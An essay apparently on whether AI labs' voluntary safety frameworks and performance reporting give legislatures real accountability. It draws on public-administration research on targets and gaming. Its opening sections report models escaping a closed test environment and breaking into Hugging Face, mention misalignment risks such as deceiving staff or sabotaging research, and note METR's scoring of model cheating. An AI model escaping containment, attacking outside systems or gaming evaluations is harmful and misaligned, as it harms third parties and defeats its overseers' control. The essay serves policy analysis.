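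A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards required for a model with High cyber ability, including protection against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Misalignment here means that the model works against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI had a system to monitor internal use of the model, but it acknowledged that the system did not work in real time and would not be an adequate safeguard against these risks.

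The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). The company argued that it needed the safeguards only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

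The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's description of the risk, but the safeguards column contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since the safeguards against misalignment seem meant to address that risk, which, as described, requires a model with long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, thought the documents were unambiguous. His reading is more natural for anyone who looks up what the company must do at the High level.

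OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) conceded that the wording of the company's commitment was ambiguous, explained what the company had meant, and promised clearer wording in a later version. OpenAI therefore settled the meaning of its own commitment in the document that accompanied the release. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

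Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, someone still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored higher than any other model on measures of autonomous work, and that the company therefore could not show that the new one lacked long-range autonomy. California's attorney general could take up the complaint, but the office would not say whether it was investigating.

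### Whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were Critical

A bigger dispute arose in July over the framework's next level, Critical. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face. Under the framework, when a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

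Several safety advocates thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the system had worked by itself over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, with a board committee overseeing the review, and would publish a technical report. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed its earlier models, including Sol, at the High level.

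Both sides can find support in the definition of Critical. A model can qualify by exploiting unknown flaws, but only if they are "of all severity levels". Johnston conceded that this phrase left room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. Qualifying might require an attack that takes deep control of an operating system.

A model can also qualify through a new kind of attack on well-protected targets. This route doesn't require flaws of every severity, and it seems closer to what happened. But someone still has to decide whether the attack was new and whether Hugging Face was well protected, and neither term comes with a test that a journalist or legislator could apply.

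OpenAI disclosed that the models had been running with reduced cyber refusals, so they were less likely than usual to turn down requests to carry out cyberattacks. This doesn't help the company's case much, because the framework requires it to judge a model's abilities with refusals almost removed, in case a determined attacker finds a way past them.

The incident also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had said then that High cyber ability together with long-range autonomy would require safeguards against misalignment. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy, so Johnston asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI might reply that it learned how autonomous the models were only from the attack. Even so, OpenAI could no longer settle the dispute through its reading of the framework. The remaining questions were what the models could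 do and which protections were in place in July, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence on both.

### Nobody outside has to rule

Neither dispute ended in a public ruling. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) argues that this is how voluntary commitments generally work. Rost rated six ways of governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on accountability and five other qualities. On accountability, he rated the laboratories' voluntary commitments "failing", AISI "adequate", and the US medical device regulator, which can order a product off the market, "strong".

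Rost used Bovens's account of accountability and found that the commitments met none of its conditions. The companies choose what information to release, they don't have to justify their decisions to any forum, and no outside body can impose consequences. One of his examples is Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision. Some observers thought it weakened several commitments, but no one outside the company had the authority to demand a justification.

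These ratings depend heavily on Rost's judgment, since he designed the method and assigned them all himself. He accepts that another analyst could disagree on the borderline ones, and he wants others to repeat the exercise. With only six cases, he also can't tell whether voluntary commitments do badly because the models are so capable or because the arrangements are voluntary. A legislature can address the second cause, and the good result for medical devices suggests that legal powers help.

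Rost's rating of "None" also seems too strong. METR has seen unpublished evidence and publicly criticised Anthropic's conclusions, which is more outside information than Rost allows for. By the time he wrote, SB 53 also provided for penalties against companies that violated their frameworks, though he discusses the law mainly as a requirement to report incidents. The disputes over OpenAI support a narrower version of his argument. The company explained itself in February but declined to answer the main question in July, and Nolan, as a journalist, could not make it answer. The rating doesn't show how often companies break their promises, since a company can keep them even when nobody can hold it to account.

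### Broken, rewritten or too weak

A company said to have failed on safety may have broken its promise, rewritten it, or kept a promise that was too weak. A legislative committee needs different evidence in each case.

Broken promises are easiest to establish when the promise was simple. The companies that signed up at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A committee can check this by writing to ask for the document. British legislators have used a letter to pursue a complaint about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

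Stelling and colleagues report that Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, despite a commitment to share such results. Grok 4's results on cyber tests also exceeded specific capability thresholds in xAI's framework, though the framework was still a draft at the time and it is debatable whether it bound the company. In August xAI published the final framework without those thresholds, so a committee that read only that version would not learn that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

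A company may have good reason to rewrite a commitment, such as learning that the old rule was useless. Anthropic gave detailed reasons for dropping its pledge to pause. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and they note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company records and explains its changes. A committee examining a company's decision needs both versions of the commitment, with their dates, and needs to know which one the company was using at the time.

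Even a company that is open about revising its safety framework can do so at an awkward time. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. The rewrite was still unfinished in August 2026, when OpenAI was already evaluating Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was late but broke no commitment, because it had only said that it expected to make the update by then.

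When a commitment is too weak, the failure can be the hardest kind to show, because the company can prove that it complied. For example, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if it has rigorously confirmed the competitor's release and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These are real limits, but if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards within them, it would comply with its commitment while giving the public less protection than before.

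The promise to halt at the Critical level has a similar weakness. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate.

A law that makes companies follow their safety frameworks doesn't ensure that the frameworks are adequate if companies can choose what goes into them. Johnston said that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it, but lets the company change the plan. A committee can't judge from compliance records whether such a plan is good enough. Its members have to decide how much risk to let the company take with other people's safety.

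## Whether reporting against targets displaces political accountability

A committee can use a company's report to ask whether the company did what it promised, which is an easier question than how much risk to allow. Critics of performance measurement in government have long suspected that easy questions like this crowd out harder ones, and their argument can also be applied to AI companies.

1. The company chooses the performance measure and sets the target.
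2. It reports its results against that target.
3. Legislators are short of time, so they ask whether the company met the target.
4. They never reach the prior question of how much risk is acceptable.
5. The company has then answered that question for them, because its target implies a level of risk it considers acceptable.

If all this happens, performance-based accountability has displaced political accountability without anyone voting for the change. Evidence could settle what companies choose and report, and what legislators ask or fail to ask. The conclusion that the company has answered the question depends more on logic than on evidence.

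### A filter that meets its target

A hypothetical company promises that its chatbot's filter will block at least 99% of requests for help with serious crimes. In one year, users make 100,000 such requests and the filter blocks 99,000. The company has met its target, and an auditor could confirm the figures, but 1,000 harmful requests have succeeded.

Whether 1,000 successes are tolerable depends on facts that the percentage leaves out. Most people would probably accept that number if the users wanted to forge parking permits, but hardly anyone would if even a few of them got working instructions for a biological weapon. It also depends on how many legitimate questions a stricter filter would block. Suppose the company could cut the successes to 100 only by using a filter that also turned away 50,000 legitimate questions from chemists and medical students. Engineers can estimate both numbers,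 but whether to use that filter is a political question because it means deciding whose interests should give way.

The company can also keep meeting its target while the danger grows. If use of the chatbot rises tenfold and the filter still blocks 99% of harmful requests, 10,000 get through instead of 1,000. The company could also report progress without making any. If use stayed the same but the company widened its definition of harmful requests to include another 100,000 that are easy to block, the filter would block 199,000 out of 200,000. The rate would rise to 99.5%, but the same 1,000 would get through.

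A user who keeps trying has a better chance of succeeding than the target rate. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower if the company closes the account, or higher if the user learns from each refusal. A committee would learn more by asking how many people got past the safeguards and what they obtained than by asking for the percentage.

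### Choosing the measure and the pass mark

AI companies choose their own measures, as OpenAI did for Astra and Anthropic does for its roadmap. That alone doesn't prevent a legislature from overseeing them, since government agencies often choose their measures too. *Public Accountability* (Dubnick and Frederickson, 2011), a study of performance measurement in American government, describes how the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 had federal agencies write their own plans, pick measures and report on them every year. In 2009 the Obama White House asked agency heads to choose a few high-priority goals, and one commentator praised it for recognising that agencies should set priorities. But Congress writes an agency's purposes into law and can object if a measure doesn't fit them, while there may be no such law for an AI company's targets.

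Management by objectives, which the management writer Peter Drucker set out in 1954, also offers an argument for involving the people who will be judged. It assumed that employees who helped set goals would be motivated to reach them and willing to answer for them. The Nixon administration adopted it in 1973 and most observers had dismissed it by 1976, though some American cities were still using it in the 1990s. Even under this approach, employees agreed on their goals with a manager, but an AI company has no one in that position when it writes its safety framework.

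Control over the pass mark is more troubling. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law of 2002, put heavy pressure on schools to raise test results. Dubnick and Frederickson, drawing on the education historian Diane Ravitch, recount how New York State converted low percentage scores on parts of its statewide exam into a 65, which was a pass. The Cleveland school district dropped the scores of pupils who had not been enrolled for the whole year, and its overall results improved significantly. An AI company that decides what counts as a harmful request or a successful attack could likewise improve its results without falsifying anything. METR, which had no product to sell, got figures for GPT-5.6 Sol that differed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored cheating.

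### What reporting can achieve without a forum

Dubnick and Frederickson mainly criticize the belief, which they consider widespread and unproven, that accountability mechanisms alone can deliver efficient control, democratic legitimacy and effective performance. They distinguish accountability before the fact from accountability after it. Codes of conduct, reporting duties and performance targets apply beforehand and are meant to make people behave as if they will have to answer for what they do. After the fact, someone has to explain what went wrong and may face consequences for it.

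Dubnick and Frederickson illustrate this with a stop sign at a road junction. Drivers stop because they expect others to stop, and because a driver who ignores the sign and causes a crash will be held responsible. In their account, government reformers came to rely on the sign alone. They had staff sign an ethics code to reduce corruption, and imposed targets to improve services. Dubnick and Frederickson regard a target as accountability in name only when nothing connects it to a later judgment.

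A safety framework with published results is a before-the-fact mechanism in this sense. It may still do some good, because staff may work harder on a figure they know the company will publish. But Dubnick and Frederickson found little evidence that performance measurement causes better performance, though the agency officials they discuss tended to believe it does. They call the supposed link untested, which is weaker than calling it false.

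Beryl Radin, a scholar of public administration, makes the stronger criticism. In a 2006 work cited by Dubnick and Frederickson, she claims that efforts to improve agencies through accountability mechanisms tend to have the opposite effect. Agencies are held to account more for completing the required procedures and paperwork than for fulfilling their main purpose, and reporting takes time and money away from that purpose. Radin is describing a problem in the organisation that reports, while the displacement argument is about the legislature that reads the reports. The two problems could reinforce each other if a company put its effort into a thorough report and a committee mistook that thoroughness for evidence of safety.

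The accounting scholar Michael Power wrote about auditing in *Besieged by number-crunchers*, a newspaper article from the mid-1990s. Millions of people in Britain, including doctors, teachers and police officers, had recently become subject to audits for the first time. Power thought that organisations had begun to favour what they could count over what they had to judge, and that audits offered a comforting illusion of control over things that may be uncontrollable. Failures rarely discredited auditing, and the usual response to the collapse of the bank BCCI and of Robert Maxwell's business empire was to call for more of it.

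Power (1999) extended the argument to book length in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. He questioned how audits produce assurance, and argued that they impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with unintended harmful effects. Checking becomes a ritual when people are reassured that it took place, regardless of what it could find out. In the invented example, an auditor's certificate that the filter blocked 99% would be accurate, and could reassure a committee that did not know what the other requests contained.

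Power's newspaper article comes closest to the displacement argument. He wrote that Britain had allowed a narrow idea of audit to "displace other kinds of accountability". But he also thought strict outside oversight was necessary because public bodies and businesses tend towards fraud and waste without it. He wanted a better balance between formal audits and accountability that is public, local and face to face. A hearing where a company's chief executive must answer questions would be public and face to face.

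Power's work on auditing gives good reasons to look for displacement, but it doesn't establish how often it happens. In *The audit society*, an article reconsidering his earlier book, Power (2000) accepted that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that auditing had grown outside Britain too. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, rejected the label altogether. Power's own list of audits ranges from value-for-money audits to stress audits and democracy audits, which may not all have the same effects. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) concluded that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even enhance them.

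### Whether legislators stop at the target

The displacement argument depends most on what legislators do with a report, which is also what its supporters are most inclined to assume. Legislators are short of time, and a number with a target beside it takes a minute to read. This makes the assumption plausible, for the reasons McCubbins and Schwartz gave in explaining why Congress prefers fire alarms to police patrols.

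Officials have confused meeting a target with being accountable. Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office scored federal programmes with a questionnaire about their purpose, planning, management and results. The original version described a programme's total score as "the percent accountable", so a programme could apparently be rated accountable before any member of Congress had questioned it. But this was the White House's wording, and only studies of how legislators used such scores can show whether those legislators made the same mistake.

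Dubnick and Frederickson give a reason to doubt that reporting against targets displaces political accountability. They call the belief that performance measures influence policy one of the great fallacies of public life. They rank changing circumstances as the most important influence, followed by changing values, rhetoric and winning coalitions, and cite the abolition of slavery, the New Deal and the civil rights movement. Politicians who support a programme treat favourable figures as facts, while its opponents treat the same figures as slanted. If legislators behave this way, the displacement argument is weaker, because members who use numbers mainly to argue their side are unlikely to let a number end the discussion.

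AI safety may be different, though, because fewer people can challenge a company's figures. Parents and teachers have their own experience of a school and will dispute a score that contradicts it, but nobody outside the company has any experience of the 1,000 requests that got past its filter, at least until one of them leads to an attack. Legislators therefore have fewer reasons to investigate the figure.

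Dubnick and Frederickson give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of food and medicines, as a case where reports left out the political question. The FDA has to let new drugs reach the market quickly and also assure the public that they are safe. These aims conflict. Officials at federal agencies with competing goals regularly acknowledged such conflicts in interviews, but the agencies' performance reports described the goals as if they were compatible. Dubnick and Frederickson thought that some measures were attempts to gloss over the conflict, as if good enough management could satisfy both sides. In their view, how far to favour speed over safety is a policy question that measurement is badly suited to answer.

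In the 1990s the FDA moved towards partnership with the companies it regulated, which paid fees and expected timely reviews in return. Two drugs approved under these arrangements, Vioxx and Bextra, came off the market in 2004 and 2005 after the discovery of dangerous side effects that had been known but not disclosed.

But politicians kept fighting over the question elsewhere after it had disappeared from the FDA's performance reports. Dubnick and Frederickson describe the agency's emphasis moving back and forth as political forces changed, with Congress, the executive branch and the drug industry all involved. Anthropic's Risk Reports are in one respect more open than the FDA's reports, because they state whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. A committee that disagrees can challenge that judgment directly.

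The easiest claim to accept is that the company itself ends up deciding how much risk is acceptable. If it runs its models at some level of risk and nobody with authority has set a different level, the public lives with the company's choice. But this would be just as true if the company had published nothing, since that would not move the decision to Parliament or Congress.

"Displaces" is a slightly misleading word here, because AI companies had no settled duty to answer to a legislature for the risks they took. British hospitals and schools, by contrast, were already answering to ministers and professional colleagues when the auditors arrived. At most, the companies' reports could delay a legislature in imposing such a duty. Showing that they have done so would require evidence that legislators would have acted sooner without the reports, and it is at least as likely that legislators would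 have asked less.

### Giving legislators something to enforce

Supporters of measurement make a serious argument that oversight without it tends to neglect results. Robert Behn, a scholar of public management, argued in *Rethinking Democratic Accountability* (2001) that governments hold officials to account mainly for how they handle money and whether they treat people fairly, because rules can spell those things out. Governments are much worse at holding officials to account for what they achieve, and an official can follow every rule while achieving very little.

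A target helps to correct this. If a committee asks a company whether its model is safe, the company will say that it takes safety very seriously. If the committee asks why the company promised to block 99% of harmful requests and blocked 96%, the company has to explain why it missed its own target. A member with no technical training can ask that question and repeat it the next year. Behn did not think that this solved the political problem. He asked who should decide which results to expect, and he regarded that as a question for democracy, so his view offers little support for a target that a company sets alone.

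In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that a government can be legitimate because its decisions reflect what citizens want, and also because they solve problems that citizens share. On this view, asking whether a safeguard works is already a question about legitimacy. A good committee debate about acceptable risk would be little comfort to people harmed in a preventable attack.

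Scharpf was concerned with public institutions, which are supposed to serve a common interest, whereas an AI company also has shareholders to satisfy. Citizens may also disagree about the result they want. In the filter example, a chemist who keeps running into refusals and a person who fears a chemical attack would choose different targets. Results are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, because both a very safe system and a fairly dangerous but lucky one can go several years without a catastrophe.

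The most practical reply is enforced self-regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The company drafts rules to suit its own business, and a public regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company's own compliance staff do most of the monitoring and have to tell the regulator if managers overrule them. Once the regulator has approved the rules, breaking them is an offence.

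This arrangement uses the company's knowledge of its technology, which is better than any official's. The company can also revise a rule faster than a parliament can amend a statute, and its staff may be more committed to rules they wrote themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a company might write rules that let it evade the spirit of the law. They wanted public interest groups to have access to the process so that the regulator and the company did not become too comfortable with each other.

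Under enforced self-regulation, the invented company would still propose its 99%, but it would not have the final say on the risk. The regulator could refuse and insist on 99.9%, or on a limit to the total number of successful requests. This is a good answer to the displacement argument if the regulator actually judges each proposal before approving it. If the legislature gave no instructions about how much risk to accept, the regulator would have to decide that itself, and it might simply approve whatever the industry already does. California's SB 53 does not go as far as enforced self-regulation, because it lets companies decide what their safety plans contain.

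Dubnick and Frederickson accept routine controls, and they admire commercial air travel, which has about 500,000 Americans in the air at once on a Friday afternoon. It relies on rigid procedures, constant retraining, backup systems and rewards for staff who report flaws. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to legislative hearings, expert commissions and a large reorganisation of government. Public bodies also run much of the day-to-day system, including air traffic control, so airlines don't decide how close together aircraft may fly.

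### Conditions for measures to inform political judgment

A measure supplements political judgment when someone answerable to voters has decided, or at least approved, the level of risk the target allows. That could be the legislature, a regulator acting on its instructions, or ministers who set a limit. The company can then measure the risk without deciding how much harm the public should accept. If the company's own target is the only statement of acceptable risk, the measure has replaced political judgment.

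The report also has to be useful to a reader who disagrees with the target. For the invented filter, it has to give the number of harmful requests that succeeded as well as the percentage, define a harmful request and note any change to that definition, and describe what the successful users obtained. Dubnick and Frederickson treat measures as information that can help people ask more precise questions, and they don't insist on numbers. When the National Institutes of Health, the US agency for medical research, first had to report on its performance, it wrote short narratives of discoveries. One official explained that just counting things would not show the public what it was getting for its money. The agency later moved to standard annual figures, while the White House budget office was raising its demands. An AI company could also use narrative to describe the ten worst requests its filter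 missed, in confidence if necessary.

A legislature's inquiry must not end just because a company has met its target. A committee has to be free to say that the target was too weak, with some prospect that a stricter rule will follow. If meeting the target protects the company from further questions, legislators have given up political accountability, whether or not they meant to.

A measure's usefulness also depends on whether people agree about the goal. Dubnick and Frederickson observe that fairly uncontroversial programmes, such as those of the Postal Service and the Social Security Administration, lend themselves to performance measurement. They also warn governments not to expect outside contractors to resolve conflicts between public goals. A legislature that lets an AI developer weigh speed against safety when writing its own safety rules is expecting much the same of it, even though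 the developer isn't a government contractor.

AI safety reports cover both settled and disputed goals. Hardly anyone objects to a company running its tests on schedule, so a committee can let an auditor check the schedule and spend its hearing on disputed matters, such as the 1,000 requests that got past the company's safeguards.

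## What legislatures did with performance reports from governments

Public agencies have reported against targets to elected bodies for decades, and their record is the closest available test of the displacement argument. If the argument were right, we would expect legislators to have read that an agency had met its targets and looked no further. Researchers mostly found that legislators paid the reports little attention of any kind.

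### The American performance acts

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires US federal agencies to write a strategic plan with long-term goals and an annual plan with measurable goals for the year, and to report every year against their own measures. An agency must consult Congress while it writes the strategic plan, so members have a chance to dispute its aims before anyone measures its results.

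Congress got little out of agencies' performance reports, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *GPRA Modernization Act of 2010* (2010), a report on the bill that revised the Government Performance and Results Act. The committee saw little evidence that agencies had seriously considered outside views when setting their goals. It complained that some agencies consulted Congress only after they had largely written their plans and cleared them within the executive branch. Agencies also often had to update their plans just before a presidential election, and a new president could make the update useless within months.

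Congress was free to ignore the plans and reports it received. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* (2012) describes them as submitted to Congress "for its potential use". According to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2003), the Act was only as good as the goals each agency set, and some agencies still had not set appropriate ones.

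The revision became law in January 2011. Strategic plans now follow the president's four-year term, and agencies must consult both majority and minority members of the relevant committees at least every two years. According to LegiScan's summary of the final text, *GPRA Modernization Act of 2010* (2010), each plan must describe how it incorporates the views of Congress. The Senate committee's version also required agencies to name the official responsible for each annual goal and explain how they would ensure their data were reliable. Naming an official gives a committee someone to summon, which eases the problem of many hands.

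### Congress and the programme ratings

The questionnaire with which George W. Bush's White House scored programmes came between the two acts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) called it the Program Assessment Rating Tool, and GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2005), by Congress's own auditors, gives the weights of its four sections:

score = 0.2 × purpose + 0.1 × planning + 0.2 × management + 0.5 × results

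A programme that scored zero on results and full marks on everything else would get 50%. OMB turned the scores into grades from "effective" to "ineffective". When it judged the evidence or the measures too poor, it recorded "results not demonstrated" regardless of the score.

OMB rated half of the 234 programmes in the first round as lacking evidence of results. By 2004 it had rated 607 programmes, and the share had fallen to 29%. Norcross and Adamson report in *An Analysis of the Office of Management and Budget's Program Assessment Rating Tool* that the ratings eventually covered 973 programmes and 96% of the federal budget. When OMB reassessed programmes that had lacked evidence, 86% of them earned "adequate" or better. Agencies had evidently learned to supply measures, but GAO found only limited evidence that the programmes were achieving more.

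Congress showed less interest than the agencies did. OMB sent committees the ratings for the programmes they oversaw, with a list of what it planned to rate next, and got little response. GAO interviewed staff from both parties on the committees responsible for four agencies. Most did not think the ratings suited their needs. Many doubted that OMB's goals and measures were useful, and some objected to how it had divided the government into programmes. Most said they would be more likely to use the ratings if OMB consulted them early about which programmes to rate and what evidence to use. GAO warned against generalising from four agencies, though it had heard similar concerns in an earlier review.

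Senator Tom Coburn, who chaired a June 2006 hearing on the ratings, had a simpler explanation for why Congress largely ignored them. "We're lazy," he said, according to Nextgov's *Congress hears debate on PART's value* (2006). OMB Watch (2006), a watchdog group, told the hearing that Congress should continue to do so, arguing that the ratings were biased towards the White House's idea of success.

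That month the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that restricted spending on the ratings at the departments of Labor, Education, and Health and Human Services. Fraser and Muccio (2006), in *House Appropriators' PART Prohibition Perpetuates Wasteful Spending*, saw the restriction as a response to OMB's exposure of failing programmes in the area the bill funded. They wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted the ratings used to cut spending. Members may also have resented the president's staff deciding how programmes were judged. GAO had found that OMB sometimes replaced goals and measures from the agencies' plans under the 1993 Act, substituting its own judgment for a wide range of other interests.

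Neither explanation fits a legislature made complacent by good scores. The appropriators were fighting over who should judge the programmes and by what standard, the kind of argument that targets are supposed to replace.

### Public Service Agreements

The British government introduced Public Service Agreements, sets of targets that the Treasury attached to each department's funding, in 1998. Ministers promised that the agreements would bring "a fundamental change in the accountability of government to Parliament and the people".

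*Performance anxiety* (Talbot and Johnson, 2007) reported a study of seven select committees, the standing groups of MPs that each investigate a policy area, from 2002 to 2005. The committees covered departments with large budgets, including health, education and defence. They had data on 270 targets and mentioned 47 of them, about 17%, in their annual reports. Of their 156 other reports, 36 referred to the agreements, usually superficially. Yet the Liaison Committee, a joint body for all the select committees, had advised them to scrutinise the agreements regularly.

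Talbot and Johnson also surveyed MPs and committee clerks, but do not report how many answered. MPs did not believe the agreements had significantly changed how the government accounted for itself. One Labour backbencher said, "Weighing the pig never made it any fatter!" Neither MPs nor clerks thought committees had enough resources to scrutinise the agreements properly.

The MPs had some reason for their scepticism. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, had just found that one in five of the departments' data systems for monitoring targets was either unfit for that purpose or did not exist. The targets were also less closely tied to funding than they appeared. A senior official told Talbot and Johnson that the Treasury had settled funding with several departments months before anyone began to negotiate their next targets.

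One reply to the survey bears directly on displacement, because it describes a target that prompted a political question. A respondent from the education committee asked why the government had a target of 50% participation in higher education at all, and reported that the department could not explain it convincingly. The committee had found it very hard to have any useful discussion of such questions with the department.

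The study is good evidence of neglect but weaker evidence of displacement, because it has no figures from before 1998 to show whether committees once asked more about aims. A committee could also have investigated a subject such as hospital waiting times without mentioning the agreement that set a target for them.

### Politicians as readers

*Performance information for democracy* (Pollitt, 2006) reviewed the limited research on how ministers, members of parliament and citizens use performance information. This research suggested that politicians and citizens seldom value performance reports, evaluations or audits highly. In 2007 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published an overview of 32 countries, only six of which reported that their legislature helped to monitor progress against performance measures.

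Van de Walle and Cornelissen (2014), in *Performance Reporting*, later reviewed studies from several countries. Dutch aldermen seldom used the information, and decision-makers often preferred to talk to civil servants. The review also quotes Johnson and Talbot's full study, which concluded that performance reports were challenging Parliament more than the government. More data does not help a committee that lacks the staff to analyse it, and the government already knows what the figures leave out.

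Politicians differ in how much they use performance information. In Norwegian municipalities, leading councillors used it more than backbenchers, although mayors used it far less. In Scotland, health committee members from the governing parties who later became ministers had used it less than their colleagues. Demaj and Summermatter, in *What Should We Know About Politicians' Performance Information Need and Use?*, call the evidence on parliamentarians limited and contradictory, which seems right.

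Most of these studies also look for cases where a politician reads a report and then acts on it, but Van de Walle and Cornelissen point out that politicians gather information in less formal ways too. Scottish members often used performance figures to position themselves, for instance by attacking the integrity of the data, much as Dubnick and Frederickson would expect.

### Targets in the English health service

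Unlike MPs, hospital managers could not ignore targets. From 2001 the Department of Health in England published a star rating for each organisation in the National Health Service, based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most. Managers of badly rated organisations faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this "targets and terror" and compares it with the way the Soviet Union ran its factories.

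Reported performance improved a great deal. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004, 5.3% did, although more people were coming in. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on waiting lists had been waiting that long.

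The ambulance figures show how much the target's effect depended on sanctions. From 1996 ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once the target counted heavily towards their star ratings, performance jumped, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

Some of the improvement was false. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Accurately recorded times tail off gradually, but the times from these services spiked at the limit. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering the building.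 Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a target for finding patients a bed.

Independent checks gave lower figures than the official ones. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and in five cases this came out only after pressure from outsiders. The Audit Commission, which checked health spending in England, found reporting errors at 19 of the 41 trusts it spot-checked and deliberate misreporting at three.

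Some of the genuine improvement in waiting times came from making other patients wait longer. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a later paper on health policy, cites research that found hospitals were treating the people who had waited longest ahead of those with more urgent needs. Displacement therefore did occur in the health service, but within hospitals, where reducing measured waits took priority over unmeasured care. A separate study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

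Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. Hospitals supplied many of the figures on which the government judged them, and the government wanted good results too. Bevan and Hood suggested that a suspicious reader might conclude that central government preferred not to check. They did not want to abolish targets, since the alternatives had also failed. They proposed proper audits of the data, some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors would measure and when, and more visits in person. In support of visits, they cited research on nursing homes in the US and Australia, where inspection teams nearly always get a useful tip from a member of staff.

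In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) found all three classic kinds of gaming across the wider British system of targets. Managers hold back performance so that next year's target will not rise, let good performance fall to the minimum required, or meet the target at the expense of whatever it does not measure.

### Frequent reporting in aid agencies

Targets can also do harm when nobody cheats. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance* summarises research on more than 14,000 foreign aid projects over 40 years. Agencies got better results when their staff could act independently than when headquarters supervised them closely with narrow measures. The advantage was greater in unstable countries and on projects whose results were hard to measure.

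When the US Agency for International Development pays for training, for example, it usually counts the people trained and reports the total to Congress as evidence of success. This gives its contractors a reason to train as many people as possible, whether or not they will ever use the skill. Staff who must report numbers also often avoid sensible risks, because any failure will show up in the next report. The research found close control more useful for tasks such as delivering medicine or building a road, where the work is predictable and a count measures most of what matters.

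Some safety work at AI companies, such as running a set of tests on schedule, is predictable in this way. Investigating why a model behaves deceptively is closer to the aid projects that did badly under narrow targets. If a legislature demanded monthly figures on both, the testing might become more punctual while the research got worse.

### Committees that used the data

In 2003 the House of Commons Public Administration Committee published a report on government targets. It described a large hospital that had met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to Bevan and Hood, records of clinical incidents showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. With evidence from outside the performance report, the committee could show that the target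 itself was doing damage.

Voters can also reveal how a target is being met. During the 2005 election campaign, a member of the public told Tony Blair, apparently to his surprise, that the target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours had stopped people booking further ahead. Many practices had found that they could easily meet the target by refusing advance bookings.

The US Congress held hearings in response to some programme ratings and cited some in committee reports. Officials at one agency told GAO that a good rating greatly helped them win support from both parties for a bigger budget. So the data did reach some members, often through someone with an interest in the result.

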